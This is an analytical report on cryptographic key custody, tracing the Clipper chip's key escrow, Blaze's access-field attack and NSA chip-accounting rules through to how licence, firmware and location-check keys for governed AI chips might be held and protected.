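Suppose a thief steals only KC2, which is 1101. If the device key were 0000, KC1 would have to be 1101, and if the key were 1111, KC1 would have to be 0010. Each of the 16 possible keys matches exactly one possible value of KC1, and all those values are equally likely, so the thief learns nothing about the device key.

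Cutting the key in half would have been much weaker than splitting it with XOR. A thief with 40 of the 80 bits would have had only 2^40 possibilities left to try, about a trillion, which a few fast computers could search in the 1990s. With one XOR part, he would still have had to search all 2^80. Some cryptographers seem to have confused the two methods, and Blaze corrected one of them in a 1998 mailing-list email, *Re: Brute forcing half a Clipper key*. He added that one part contains no information about the key only if the random value is truly random. Clipper's KC1 came from the same seeds as KU, so the protection also depended on the quality of the workstation's random number generator.

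### Who could have misused the keys

Each group did only part of the job. Escrow officers watched the chips being programmed and loaded key parts into the police decryption machine, but they could not program chips or use the machine to listen to calls. The people who held the family key never held device key parts, and the programme manager could see key parts only with an escrow officer present.

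To get a device key, police had to send both agents a certification naming the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, and the serial numbers of the chip and the decryption machine. A government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised. Two officers from each agent then carried the encrypted key parts to the police site, checked that they had the right machine, and typed in the date when the authority expired. Releasing one key therefore took four people from two departments, which is stricter than the Navy's two-person rule.

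When the wiretap ended, the police were supposed to erase the key from the machine and send both agents a confirmation. If it didn't arrive, the agents would alert the Justice Department. Erasing the key mattered because it could unlock every call the chip had ever made or would make. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) acknowledged that the chip had no technical limit on this access and relied on administrative procedures instead.

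The programming workstation was probably the weakest point. The split protected the keys in storage, but every complete device key existed on this one machine before it went onto a chip. Anyone who could alter the software might have copied thousands of keys without the watching officers noticing. Denning and Smid write that a board would have to approve software changes and that the agents would release no keys until this control was in place. This suggests that it did not yet fully apply when staff programmed the first 17,000 chips. Denning and Smid don't say what happened to the used seeds. Someone with both seeds and a record of what the officers typed could perhaps have regenerated the keys.

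NIST changed the standard to require that the two parts be generated independently. In the sessions that Denning and Smid describe, each agent supplied its own random input, but a single machine produced both parts. NIST also conceded that the chip did not enforce two-party control. The chip allowed only one programming session, so the agents could not load their parts separately.

A laboratory could also have attacked the chip directly. NIST estimated early on that specialists would need one to four years, and $1 million to $4 million, to break into one. They would have obtained that chip's device key, along with the cipher and family key common to all the chips, which would have let them build compatible phones that police couldn't tap.

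By June 1994 the agents had not released a single key, so the release procedure had never had a real test.

### Blaze's attack on the access field

A Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid access field for the current session key. This check was meant to stop people from using Skipjack while sending police a useless field or none at all. Blaze tested the check on an encryption card that the NSA had given him, which contained a more advanced chip with the same escrow feature.

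The card rejected a field from an earlier session and any field in which Blaze had changed a single bit. But the receiving chip didn't know the sender's device key, so it could check only the field's 16-bit checksum, not whether the field contained the right session key or serial number. A random 128-bit value therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could test random values on his own card until it accepted one, then send that value with the message. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field would find nonsense.

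Denning and Smid put the average search at 42 minutes, or about 26 attempts a second. At that rate, a 32-bit checksum would have taken more than five years to defeat, so a slightly longer checksum would have stopped this attack.

They argue that the attack was impractical for phone calls. AT&T's device had no external connection for testing fields, and it timed out if a valid one didn't arrive quickly. Later cards would count failed attempts and lock. The other person's phone would also send a genuine field for the same session key, so police might have been able to use that one. The attack was a bigger problem for email, where the sender has time to search and the recipient sends nothing back.

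Blaze's attack did not expose any escrowed keys. It let users avoid the escrow system without breaking into it, so it would have worked even if the agents had guarded their safes perfectly.

### Why so few people wanted it

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. The timing gives this some support, since the New York Times put the flaw on its front page in mid-1994 and the chip soon faded away. But most of the opposition came earlier. When NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard in 1993, nearly all the companies and individuals who replied opposed it.

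The individual replies are weak evidence of public opinion, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, collected most of them. The replies from the 22 industry organisations are more informative. The table shows how many of these organisations raised each main concern.

| Concern | Industry organisations (of 22) |
|---|---|
| The government had not published details of the escrow system | 19 |
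| The cipher was secret | 15 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 |
| US products would be less competitive abroad | 8 |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 |

The most common complaint was partly that the government had not named the escrow agents or explained how they would protect the keys. By the June 1994 workshop that Oldehoeft describes, it had done both, and Smid presented the procedures to the companies. This did little to persuade them. Tandem said commercial banks would not accept government control of escrowed keys, and Hewlett-Packard said its commercial customers were wary of government solutions. Compaq was willing to use Clipper but found it too expensive, at about $15 a chip, and wanted to know the export rules. The software companies didn't want to depend on a chip. AT&T said it was selling its Clipper phones mostly to the government.

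Foreign customers were a particular difficulty, even though the government let companies export Clipper products to most buyers while restricting other strong encryption. Companies at the workshop said that foreign customers wanted their own ciphers and didn't trust American ones. DES products were already on sale in Moscow, Singapore and Stockholm. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a law article, argues that products built for wiretapping would lose sales wherever buyers could get local products without that capability. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, nobody knew whether Washington would share keys with foreign governments, or on what terms. Officials at the workshop could say only that talks were under way.

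Jarvis and Martin argue in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the threat to the global growth of American technology companies was the decisive reason the policy failed. They base this partly on interviews with people involved at the time, though only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part. Jarvis and Martin also warn that former officials and activists may be defending their own records. Still, their conclusion fits what the companies said in 1994.

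The government had also given people reason to doubt its promises. NIST assured the public that Clipper was voluntary and that the administration would not propose laws limiting encryption. But according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, released FBI documents show that the bureau thought Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory. EPIC is a privacy group that campaigned on the issue, but Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 FBI report in which the bureau also argued for banning encryption the police couldn't read.

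Custody therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure. Critics worried about theft, and Blaze still thought in 2011 that a growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target. But there is no public sign that anyone stole an escrowed key, and storing the keys more securely would not have made a foreign bank want a phone that the US government could tap. Later proposals would have let government-certified private companies hold the keys, sometimes in return for permission to export stronger encryption, but those failed too. By the end of 1999 the government had dropped the idea and lifted most of its export controls on consumer encryption.

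Fischer International told the workshop that it had been selling software with key escrow for a decade because its customers were afraid of losing their own keys. Customers accepted escrow for their own protection, but Clipper's escrow was meant to let someone else listen to their calls.

### Military GPS receivers

The US military also puts security chips in its GPS receivers, but here the government both buys the equipment and supplies the keys. GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted military signal, and a receiver needs the current key to use it.

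To load a GPS key into an older handheld receiver, a soldier selects the key on a fill device, such as the AN/CYZ-10, and connects the device to the receiver by cable. The key transfers automatically, and the receiver displays a message when the transfer is done. The soldier can also enter the length of the mission, which limits how many keys the receiver stores and presumably how many an enemy could get by capturing it.

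These receivers used classified red keys, often on paper tape. Flight International quotes a manager at the receiver manufacturer Rockwell Collins as saying that distributing these tapes was strictly controlled and "very expensive". The Pentagon therefore required a new security module, SAASM, in all receivers delivered after 1 October 2002. SAASM accepts unclassified black keys, which the military can send electronically, much as in benign fill.

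The module must contain a secret before it can decrypt its first black key, but public documents explain much less about how that secret gets there. Sandia, a US government laboratory, designed a custom chip called the Key Data Processor to handle the cryptography in military GPS receivers. IBM made the chip in a factory that the Defense Department had approved as a "Trusted Foundry". The first secret is probably loaded at the factory or at a controlled site soon afterwards, but there seems to be no public record of who loads it or whether the government keeps a copy.

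The modules also have a coating to resist tampering. According to the Rockwell Collins manager, it took several attempts to find one that did not degrade too soon.

### Counting chips in the factory

A custodian also has to stop chips from going missing before anyone loads a key. The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) sets out how contractors had to do this, though the details may have changed since. Its rules cover "controlled cryptographic items", which are unclassified but typically contain a classified design. It is unclear whether the Clipper factory followed exactly these rules, but NIST says it chose Clipper's designer partly for its secure facilities and cleared staff.

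The manufacturer had to send the NSA a written tracking procedure 90 days before production and could not start until the agency approved it. Tracking began with the photomasks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon. Each photomask and wafer had a serial number readable with the naked eye. The factory tracked the photomasks by number until it destroyed them, and the wafers until it cut them into chips. After that it only had to count the chips. Once a chip was mounted on a circuit board, the board was counted instead of the chip.

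If a wafer yielded 400 chips, and 350 went on to packaging and 45 failed their tests, five were missing. The records had to show at which workstation the loss occurred and who was working there. The manufacturer had to search for the missing chips, report the loss to the NSA within 24 hours of discovering it, and submit a written report within 30 days.

Scrap needed the same care, because a rejected chip can still reveal the design. If a wafer broke, the Defense Department recommended sealing off the area, piecing the wafer together on an adhesive sheet and vacuuming up the fragments. These steps were compulsory for wafers that were still classified, and the vacuum cleaner bag became classified material. The NSA preferred to destroy scrap itself. A manufacturer with permission to destroy it locally needed two US citizens to sign the record, the person in charge of the destruction and a witness.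 The best method was incineration, at around 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit for some types of chip.

The manufacturer and its subcontractors had to reconcile their records at least every six months and again when the work ended. Any shortage they found counted as a loss. The NSA audited the records about once a year. Finished equipment entered the normal COMSEC accounting system, usually under its own serial number.

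These rules detect theft better than the counts of paper keys did in Walker's day, because a thief has to remove a chip to steal it, whereas a paper key could be photographed and left in place. But a worker could still take a good chip and leave a reject in its place without changing the count, since individual chips had no serial numbers at that stage. The count would also miss a wafer that somebody made without recording it. To catch that, an auditor would have to compare the factory's recorded output with the silicon it bought and the hours its machines ran.

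## Which keys AI chip governance would need and who would hold them

Each Clipper chip carried a device key, and the government kept what it needed to reconstruct that key. Most proposals for AI chips don't need a government copy of the chip's own key. The more powerful keys would stay outside the chip, with whoever signs its licences or firmware. How much harm those keys could do depends largely on whether the scheme only checks a chip's location or also controls whether the chip runs.

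Location verification only checks where a chip is, and a version of it is already in use. Signed operating licences and embedded off-switches would control whether the chip runs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could do either. The published designs don't specify every key, so some details here are inference.

### Checking where a chip is

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

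One way to find a smuggled chip is to time its replies. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres is limited:

d ≤ 300 × t / 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Real networks carry signals more slowly than light travels in a vacuum, and by less direct routes. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether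 a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

A thief who copied a chip's device key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark and answer the pings while the chip ran in China. This would hide only one chip, so a smuggler with a thousand chips would need a thousand keys. The certification key, which the chipmaker uses to certify that a device key belongs to a particular chip, would be far more useful to him. With it he could certify new device keys for all thousand serial numbers, unless the verifier had kept a list of the original keys. If the landmark signs its results, a thief with the landmark's key could forge those results too.

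None of these thefts would let anyone stop a chip. Stealing the chipmaker's firmware signing key might, because whoever holds it can replace the software that answers the pings, and perhaps much else on the chip. So even a scheme that only checks location depends on a key that could be used to control the chip.

Nvidia already runs its own location check. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and network delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

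In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the tracking bill, that the company could track its chips. The report relies on Foster's account of unrecorded conversations, and Nvidia did not comment on it, though the company's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

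### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill Foster cosponsored, the Chip Security Act, would legally require some kind of check for exported AI chips. As of 5 December 2026 it is not yet law, but it is close. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). According to a July news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Senate's package of amendments would include it, along with two other bills on chip exports.

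By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and expected the combined text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the combined text, and the president has to sign it. The Act's chances look good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

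The negotiated text is not yet public, but the best guide to it is probably the version Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in late June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The final wording may differ. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The options include periodic inspections, attestations by a reliable company that it still has all its chips, and pings through a landmark server. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies.

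These are all ways of checking where chips are. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and it could later require enhanced mechanisms. A future administration might argue that these provisions allow some form of control, but not that Congress ordered it.

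Huizenga's text doesn't mention cryptographic keys, so it doesn't assign anyone to hold them. If Commerce chose pings, someone would have to create the device keys, certify them and run the landmarks. The chip designer would probably do most of this by default, since the requirements apply to companies that design chips and exempt those that only manufacture them. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user and demand the information it needs for that record, but that power probably wouldn't extend to private keys.

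The expected budget is also far too small for a key management agency. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would need ten more Commerce staff and $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process export licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

Some supporters of tracking think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. She also notes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirements, and that enhanced ones might now take about four years. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the bill's wording supports both points. The March version she quotes would have required companies to report chips that failed a check.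 The June version is looser and provides only that the final rule "may" include this requirement.

### One operating licence from request to expiry

An operating licence would go further than any of these checks, because the chip would not run without it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing and presents it as an option for governments if the risks from AI justify it, or for dealing with less trusted buyers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a narrower version in which only certain computations, such as those above a size threshold, need a licence.

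Suppose a company in Malaysia wants to run a licensed chip for three months. The chip stores the licensing authority's public key and a counter showing that it has accepted six licences. The company has the chip produce a statement of its identity and counter value, signed with its device key. The company sends the signed statement to the authority with a description of the planned use.

The authority checks the chip's certificate, owner and location. If it approves the request, it writes a licence L and signs it:

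L = (chip identity, licence number 7, 2,160 hours)

s = Sign(licence key, H(L))

The licence key can stay inside an HSM the whole time. The licence doesn't need to be secret, because it works on only one chip. The authority can email it, and the company can carry it to the data centre on a memory stick if the chip isn't connected to a network. An adversary who intercepts the licence can prevent its delivery but can't use it on another chip.

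The chip then checks that the signature matches the stored public key, that the identity is its own, and that the licence number is one higher than its counter. If all three checks succeed, it raises the counter to seven and adds 2,160 hours to a meter. The counter can't go down, so the company can't get more hours by loading the same licence again.

The meter counts down only while the chip runs, so 2,160 hours last 90 days at full-time use and 180 days if the chip runs half the time. A licence that expired on a fixed date would need a clock that the owner couldn't stop or set back. O'Gara and colleagues list both secure meters and real-time clocks among the components such mechanisms might use.

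When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives licence number eight. The authority can't end the licence sooner. If it learns on day 10 that the company has moved the chip to a forbidden laboratory, the chip can run there for another 80 days. Weekly licences would reduce this to a few days, but the authority would have to sign about 13 times as many.

A stolen device key would not be much use here. The thief could misreport the chip's location or counter to the authority, but he would still need the physical chip to use any licence he obtained. With the authority's licence key, he could license chips without the authority having a record of it, but in this design he could not stop a chip from working. To do that, he would need the firmware signing key, which would also let him remove the licence check.

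### When nobody can sign

A chip that needs a licence to run will stop without one, whether the authority has refused the request, lost its key or closed for a week. The designer could let chips keep running when licences fail to arrive, but then an owner could avoid the rules by never requesting a licence.

How many lawful users an outage would affect depends on how long licences last and how early owners renew them. Suppose every chip runs full time on 90-day licences, owners renew with 14 days left, and renewals are spread evenly over the year. A two-week outage would stop no chips, and a 30-day outage would stop about 18 per cent of them. If licences lasted seven days and owners renewed with one day left, an outage would stop every chip within eight days.

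A designer could guard against permanent loss of the licence key by storing a second public key in each chip and keeping the matching private key somewhere else. Alternatively, the chipmaker could send out firmware containing a new public key. That would make the firmware key the master key, since anyone holding it could take over the licensing.

### Off-switches

An off-switch would let someone outside the data centre order a chip to stop. The chip would check that the order carried a valid signature, named that chip or its group, and was not an old order sent again. Anyone who stole the signing key could shut down every chip that accepted its signatures, perhaps in hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories, and demand a ransom to restart them. Someone who stole the licence key could only keep chips running that should have stopped. If the off-switch also accepted orders to restart,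 a thief with its key could both shut chips down and restart chips that should stay off.

An off-switch also works only if the order reaches the chip, and an owner who expects the order can block it or disconnect the chip from outside networks. The designer could prevent this by replacing the off-switch with a short-term licence, so that the chip stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue.

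Location checks can become off-switches in the same way. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would not operate unless they could verify they were near a trusted landmark. Under the Nvidia scheme, as far as is publicly known, a failed check only raises suspicion. If a failed check disabled the chip, a power cut at the landmark could stop a lawful data centre, and anyone who stole the landmark's key could make chips pass the check anywhere.

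Chips could also have a permanent off-switch. In the flexHEG design, a chip that detects tampering can disable itself by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. The detector would be separate from the rest of the device to prevent remote triggering, the most dangerous use of such a switch. Someone with physical access could still destroy the chips by tampering with them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

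The flexHEG proposal would put an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, in the same tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It could prove, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking very large training runs that lacked approval.

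This flexibility requires more keys than a licence does. Petrie and colleagues describe what the device would do with its own keys, but this table's division of the keys held outside the device is partly inference.

| Key | Purpose | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Device signing key | Signs claims about the chip's work | Forge claims from that device, such as a false total for a training run |
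| Device decryption key | Opens models and data encrypted for that device | Copy a model that its developer meant to confine to the device |
| Firmware signing key | Authorises the guarantee processor's software | Disable the checks, spy on users or stop chips, on all devices that accept it |
| Ruleset key | Authorises changes to what chips may do | Loosen the rules for some users or block others |

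If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device is supposed to erase its secrets, including its signing key. This protects the two device keys but not the two outside keys, which their holders have to guard wherever they keep them. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. Inspection would help those states find a hidden flaw in the published firmware, but a thief with the firmware key could sign different firmware.

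The firmware signer also has to stay available. The proposal suggests that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless it installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would keep security fixes and rules current, but if the signer couldn't issue an update, even chips that needed no licence would stop. The interval would be adjustable, so whoever could shorten it would have more frequent chances to withhold an update.

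### Who might hold the keys

The chipmaker is the obvious candidate to hold the keys, because it already designs the chip and writes much of its software. It may also want control for commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers buy Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk and connect them for AI training, in breach of its terms of service. Better monitoring would let the company stop customers from using these cheaper chips in place of its expensive ones. But the chipmaker makes money from every sale, so it has little reason to refuse a licence to a large customer.

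O'Gara and colleagues' main argument for public oversight is that competition may push companies to release AI without enough care, and they think government bodies are more likely to put safety first. A single government could also link the keys to its existing export licences, so that the office that approved a chip's sale could also approve its operation. Foreign users would then depend on that government's goodwill.

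An independent body might avoid both conflicts of interest. Petrie and colleagues write that an ideal third party would carry out inspections, report only whether each side complied, and perhaps enforce the rules. They think a body that all the major powers would trust to do this is extremely difficult to find or create, and they offer flexHEGs as a technical substitute. But someone still has to sign a flexHEG's firmware, so flexHEGs only partly remove the need for a trusted party. An escrow body could have the smaller job of keeping a backup of the licence key in case the main signer lost it. The backup would prevent a permanent shutdown, but it would also be another copy that could be stolen.

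The fourth option is for several states to approve licences or rule changes together. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could set the rules, or that large new training runs could require several states' approval. Threshold signing would allow this by giving each of n states one share of the signing key, so that any t of them can produce a valid signature. A thief would therefore need t shares to sign, and any n − t + 1 states could block a signature by withholding theirs.

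With a three-of-five threshold, signing can continue if two states lose their shares or withdraw, whereas a five-of-five threshold lets any one state block everyone's licences. If each state were unavailable 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five-of-five signing would work about 77 per cent of the time and three-of-five about 99.9 per cent. In a political dispute, though, allies would probably refuse together, so three-of-five signing could be much less reliable than this.

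The same threshold also has a different effect on a licence than on an off-switch. If three of five states must sign a shutdown order, a chip keeps running until three agree to stop it, whereas if three must sign each licence, the chip stops unless three agree to let it continue. A state worried about shutdowns should prefer the off-switch, and one worried about evasion should prefer the licence.

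### Attack, coercion and lost customers

A key that controls many chips would be a very attractive target. Chipmakers' firmware keys are already central targets, but adding a way to stop chips makes a successful attack more damaging. Threshold signing would be harder to attack than a single key in one building, but it doesn't help if the honest signers approve faulty firmware. The chips themselves also remain exposed, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks by well-resourced states as an open research problem. Huizenga's text would have Commerce examine whether each enhanced mechanism might introduce new vulnerabilities.

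Better security does less to prevent coercion, because the lawful holder of a key could be the one misusing it, for example by letting a country's licences lapse during a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring might also reveal trade secrets or help a government watch its citizens. They propose building in privacy protections and basing access on rules agreed by democratic nations, but this would do little to reassure a country outside that group.

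Petrie and colleagues reply more directly by proposing some "irrevocably allowed workloads", presumably uses that nobody could later block. This would limit what a hostile key holder could do, but it conflicts with the flexibility that is supposed to be the design's main advantage. Signers who can rewrite all the firmware can also remove the protection for these workloads, while signers who can't may be unable to close a loophole that someone finds in the permitted uses. A designer has to decide in advance which risk is worse.

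Foreign buyers might go elsewhere, just as many did not want Clipper products that the US government could tap. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and the two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China's objection may matter less for sales than it would have a few years ago, because Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China. Faisal reports, however, that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. The buyers most likely to leave are probably in countries such as Malaysia, which can still get the best chips but might not want another government to track those chips.

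Supporters argue that these countries could gain from the checks. According to the original bill, the *Chip Security Act* published by Representative Huizenga's office in 2025, better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partners. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location checks could spare third countries from wider export controls. The June 2026 text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, and calls for a yearly comparison with foreign chips.

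Little evidence exists yet on how buyers would react. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds may provide some, especially if customers in Southeast Asia start ordering from other suppliers. But a customer who accepts a location check might still refuse a chip that a foreign government can switch off.

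## Which COMSEC practices carry over to AI chip keys

The NSA designed its custody rules mainly for keys that encrypt messages, so most of the rules are meant to keep outsiders from reading a key. A chip's device key needs the same protection. A signing key also needs protection from the people authorized to use it, and a foreign buyer will want protection from the government that employs them. No government has applied COMSEC rules to AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such mechanisms "unevenly mature in practice". The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from how the rules and the keys work.

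| COMSEC practice | Device keys | Signing keys |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | Only where someone loads or certifies keys | Yes, if both people check what they sign |
| Separation of duties | Yes | Yes |
| Serial-number accounting | Yes, for the chips | For signatures, not copies of the key |
| Scheduled supersession | Hardly | Yearly for licence keys, rarely for the key above them |
| Encrypted delivery | Only if keys come from outside the chip | Only for backups |
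| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, but outsiders need the reports too |
| Central audit | Yes, with physical tests | Yes, but foreign users need their own auditor |

### People and their duties

A chip can generate its own device key and release only the public half. Nobody then handles the private key, so two-person integrity isn't needed to protect it. Two-person integrity still matters at the station where the chipmaker certifies the public keys, because anyone who can submit false public keys there can create certificates for chips that don't exist. A factory that loads keys from outside the chip, as the Clipper programmers did, needs full two-person integrity.

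Two officers watching an HSM can see that nobody steals its signing key and still miss a false licence, because the screen might show a licence for one chip while the computer sends the HSM a licence for another. Each officer should calculate the hash of the licence on a separate computer and compare it with the value the HSM is about to sign. The Navy requires both people to understand the task, which here would mean that both can read a licence.

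Separation of duties carries over almost unchanged. In COMSEC, a controlling authority can approve a key without seeing it. In a licensing scheme, one office could decide who may run chips, a second could sign the licences, and a third could check the signatures against the decisions. A corrupt signer could then get away with issuing an unapproved licence only if someone in the first office helped or the third office missed the mismatch. The NSA both makes keys and acts as inspector, and a licensing scheme should not combine those roles.

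### Counting chips and signatures

Counting works better for chips than it did for paper keys. An inspector can also have each chip sign a random number, which shows that it holds the device key registered under its serial number. But a laboratory could extract the key and return the chip, and the count would still be right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips could resist such an attack.

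An audit of device keys therefore has to include physical tests. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand thoroughly, including detailed imaging of the chip. If a factory has produced n compromised devices, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

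That is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices but only about 10 per cent for 100. Sampling would probably catch a large fraud, but it could easily miss a few chips that someone altered to steal a single AI model.

For a signing key, signatures should be counted. Suppose the HSM has a counter that can't go backwards. If the counter reads 10,412 and the log has 10,411 entries, somebody has removed an entry or signed without logging it.

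This count misses signatures made outside the HSM with a stolen copy of the key, but the chips' records might reveal them. In the licence design described earlier, each chip accepts only the next number in its own sequence. If the authority has issued six licences to a chip and the chip reports accepting seven, someone else signed one. An owner who knowingly bought a forged licence would avoid asking for a genuine one, so this check works best when the owner is innocent or careless.

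### Replacing and delivering keys

Scheduled supersession adds little for device keys. A chip could replace its device key by generating a new key and signing it with the old one. But a thief who had copied the old key could do the same, and the verifier would not know which new key came from the chip.

Replacing a signing key is slow because every chip has to receive the new public key. Carmakers reduce this problem by using two levels of keys. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a manufacturer-controlled root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. If AI chips stored only the root public key, the authority could replace the intermediate licence key every year and send the new certificate with the next licence. The root key might change only once or twice in a chip's life.

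Encrypted delivery is central to EKMS and KMI, but it has a small role for AI chip keys. The private signing key should travel only as an encrypted backup, and licences don't need to be secret. The public key does need protection on its way to the chip factory, because an impostor who replaced it with their own before production would control every chip made afterwards. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, but the authority could send the key by two separate routes and have the factory compare the copies.

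### Reporting and auditing

The Navy's 24-hour reporting deadline and its tolerance of honest mistakes would suit both kinds of key. Its preponderance-of-the-evidence test for a compromise would leave too much risk for a key that every chip trusts. Replacing such a key is also harder, so the authority would need a way to do it without interrupting lawful users.

Audits could be much more frequent than the Navy's, which take place every 24 months, because software can compare an electronic log with the licence decisions every day. But a foreign buyer has little reason to rely on an auditor who works for the same government as the signers.

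### A worked design for a licence key

A hypothetical authority that licenses 100,000 chips, belonging to 500 owners, for 90 days at a time would sign about 400,000 licences a year, too many for people to read one by one. If each owner renews all its chips together, though, there are about 2,000 batches a year, or eight per working day. The design below is an illustration, not a published proposal.

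1. In a room with no network connection, officers generate a root key in one HSM and a licence key in another. The chipmaker stores the root public key in every chip. The root key signs a certificate for the licence key and goes back into a safe, with a backup at another site.
2. HSMs at two sites, A and B, hold the licence key. They sign a batch only after three of five officers have approved it, each with a separate key.
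3. The HSM numbers every signature and adds it to a log. Each log entry is hashed together with the hash before it: h(i) = H(entry i, h(i − 1)). An outside auditor receives the latest hash every day.
4. An encrypted backup of the licence key sits at a third site. Opening it takes three of five recovery cards, which people other than the officers hold.
5. The certificate lets the licence key authorise at most 8,760 running hours on any one chip, or a year of continuous use. After that, the chip needs a new licence key that the root key has certified. In an emergency, the root key can revoke the licence key sooner.

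Changing an old log entry would change every later hash. Whoever runs the log could recalculate them all, so the auditor needs a copy.

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an HSM holds a master key and signs only after a quorum approves. This is weaker than threshold signing because the complete key exists inside the HSM. Anyone who extracts it or changes the HSM's software can sign without the officers' approval. Software changes should therefore need three approvals as well.

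Suppose a smuggler pays one officer to slip ten extra chips into a batch of 200. The officer still needs approval from two colleagues. If each independently skips the check one time in ten, both will skip it one time in a hundred, and in the other 99 at least one will have a chance to notice the extra chips. Two corrupt officers would need only one careless colleague, and three could license anything. A single officer can't block licensing by refusing to sign, because the other four can carry on.

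Suppose a fire destroys site A and kills everyone there. Site B has the licence key, but the authority also needs three officers to sign. If two worked at A, two at B and one elsewhere, only three are left, and if one of them fell ill, all signing would stop until the authority replaced the dead officers. If owners renew their licences 14 days early, the authority would have two weeks to do this before any chip's licence expired. The HSM at A should wait for B to store each log entry before it releases the licence, so that the last entries survive the fire.

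A thief who extracts the licence key from the backup can sign licences without the officers or the log. Once the authority finds out, it uses the root key to revoke the stolen key and certify a new one, and honest owners load both messages with their next licence. The thief's customers won't load the revocation, so their chips keep running on forged licences until they reach the 8,760-hour limit, which gives a new chip up to a year of continuous use. A limit of 2,190 hours would cut this to three months, but the authority would have to take the root key out of its safe four times as often. If the thief had taken the root key, neither limit would help, because he could certify his own licence keys. The chipmaker would then have to replace the root public key in every chip.

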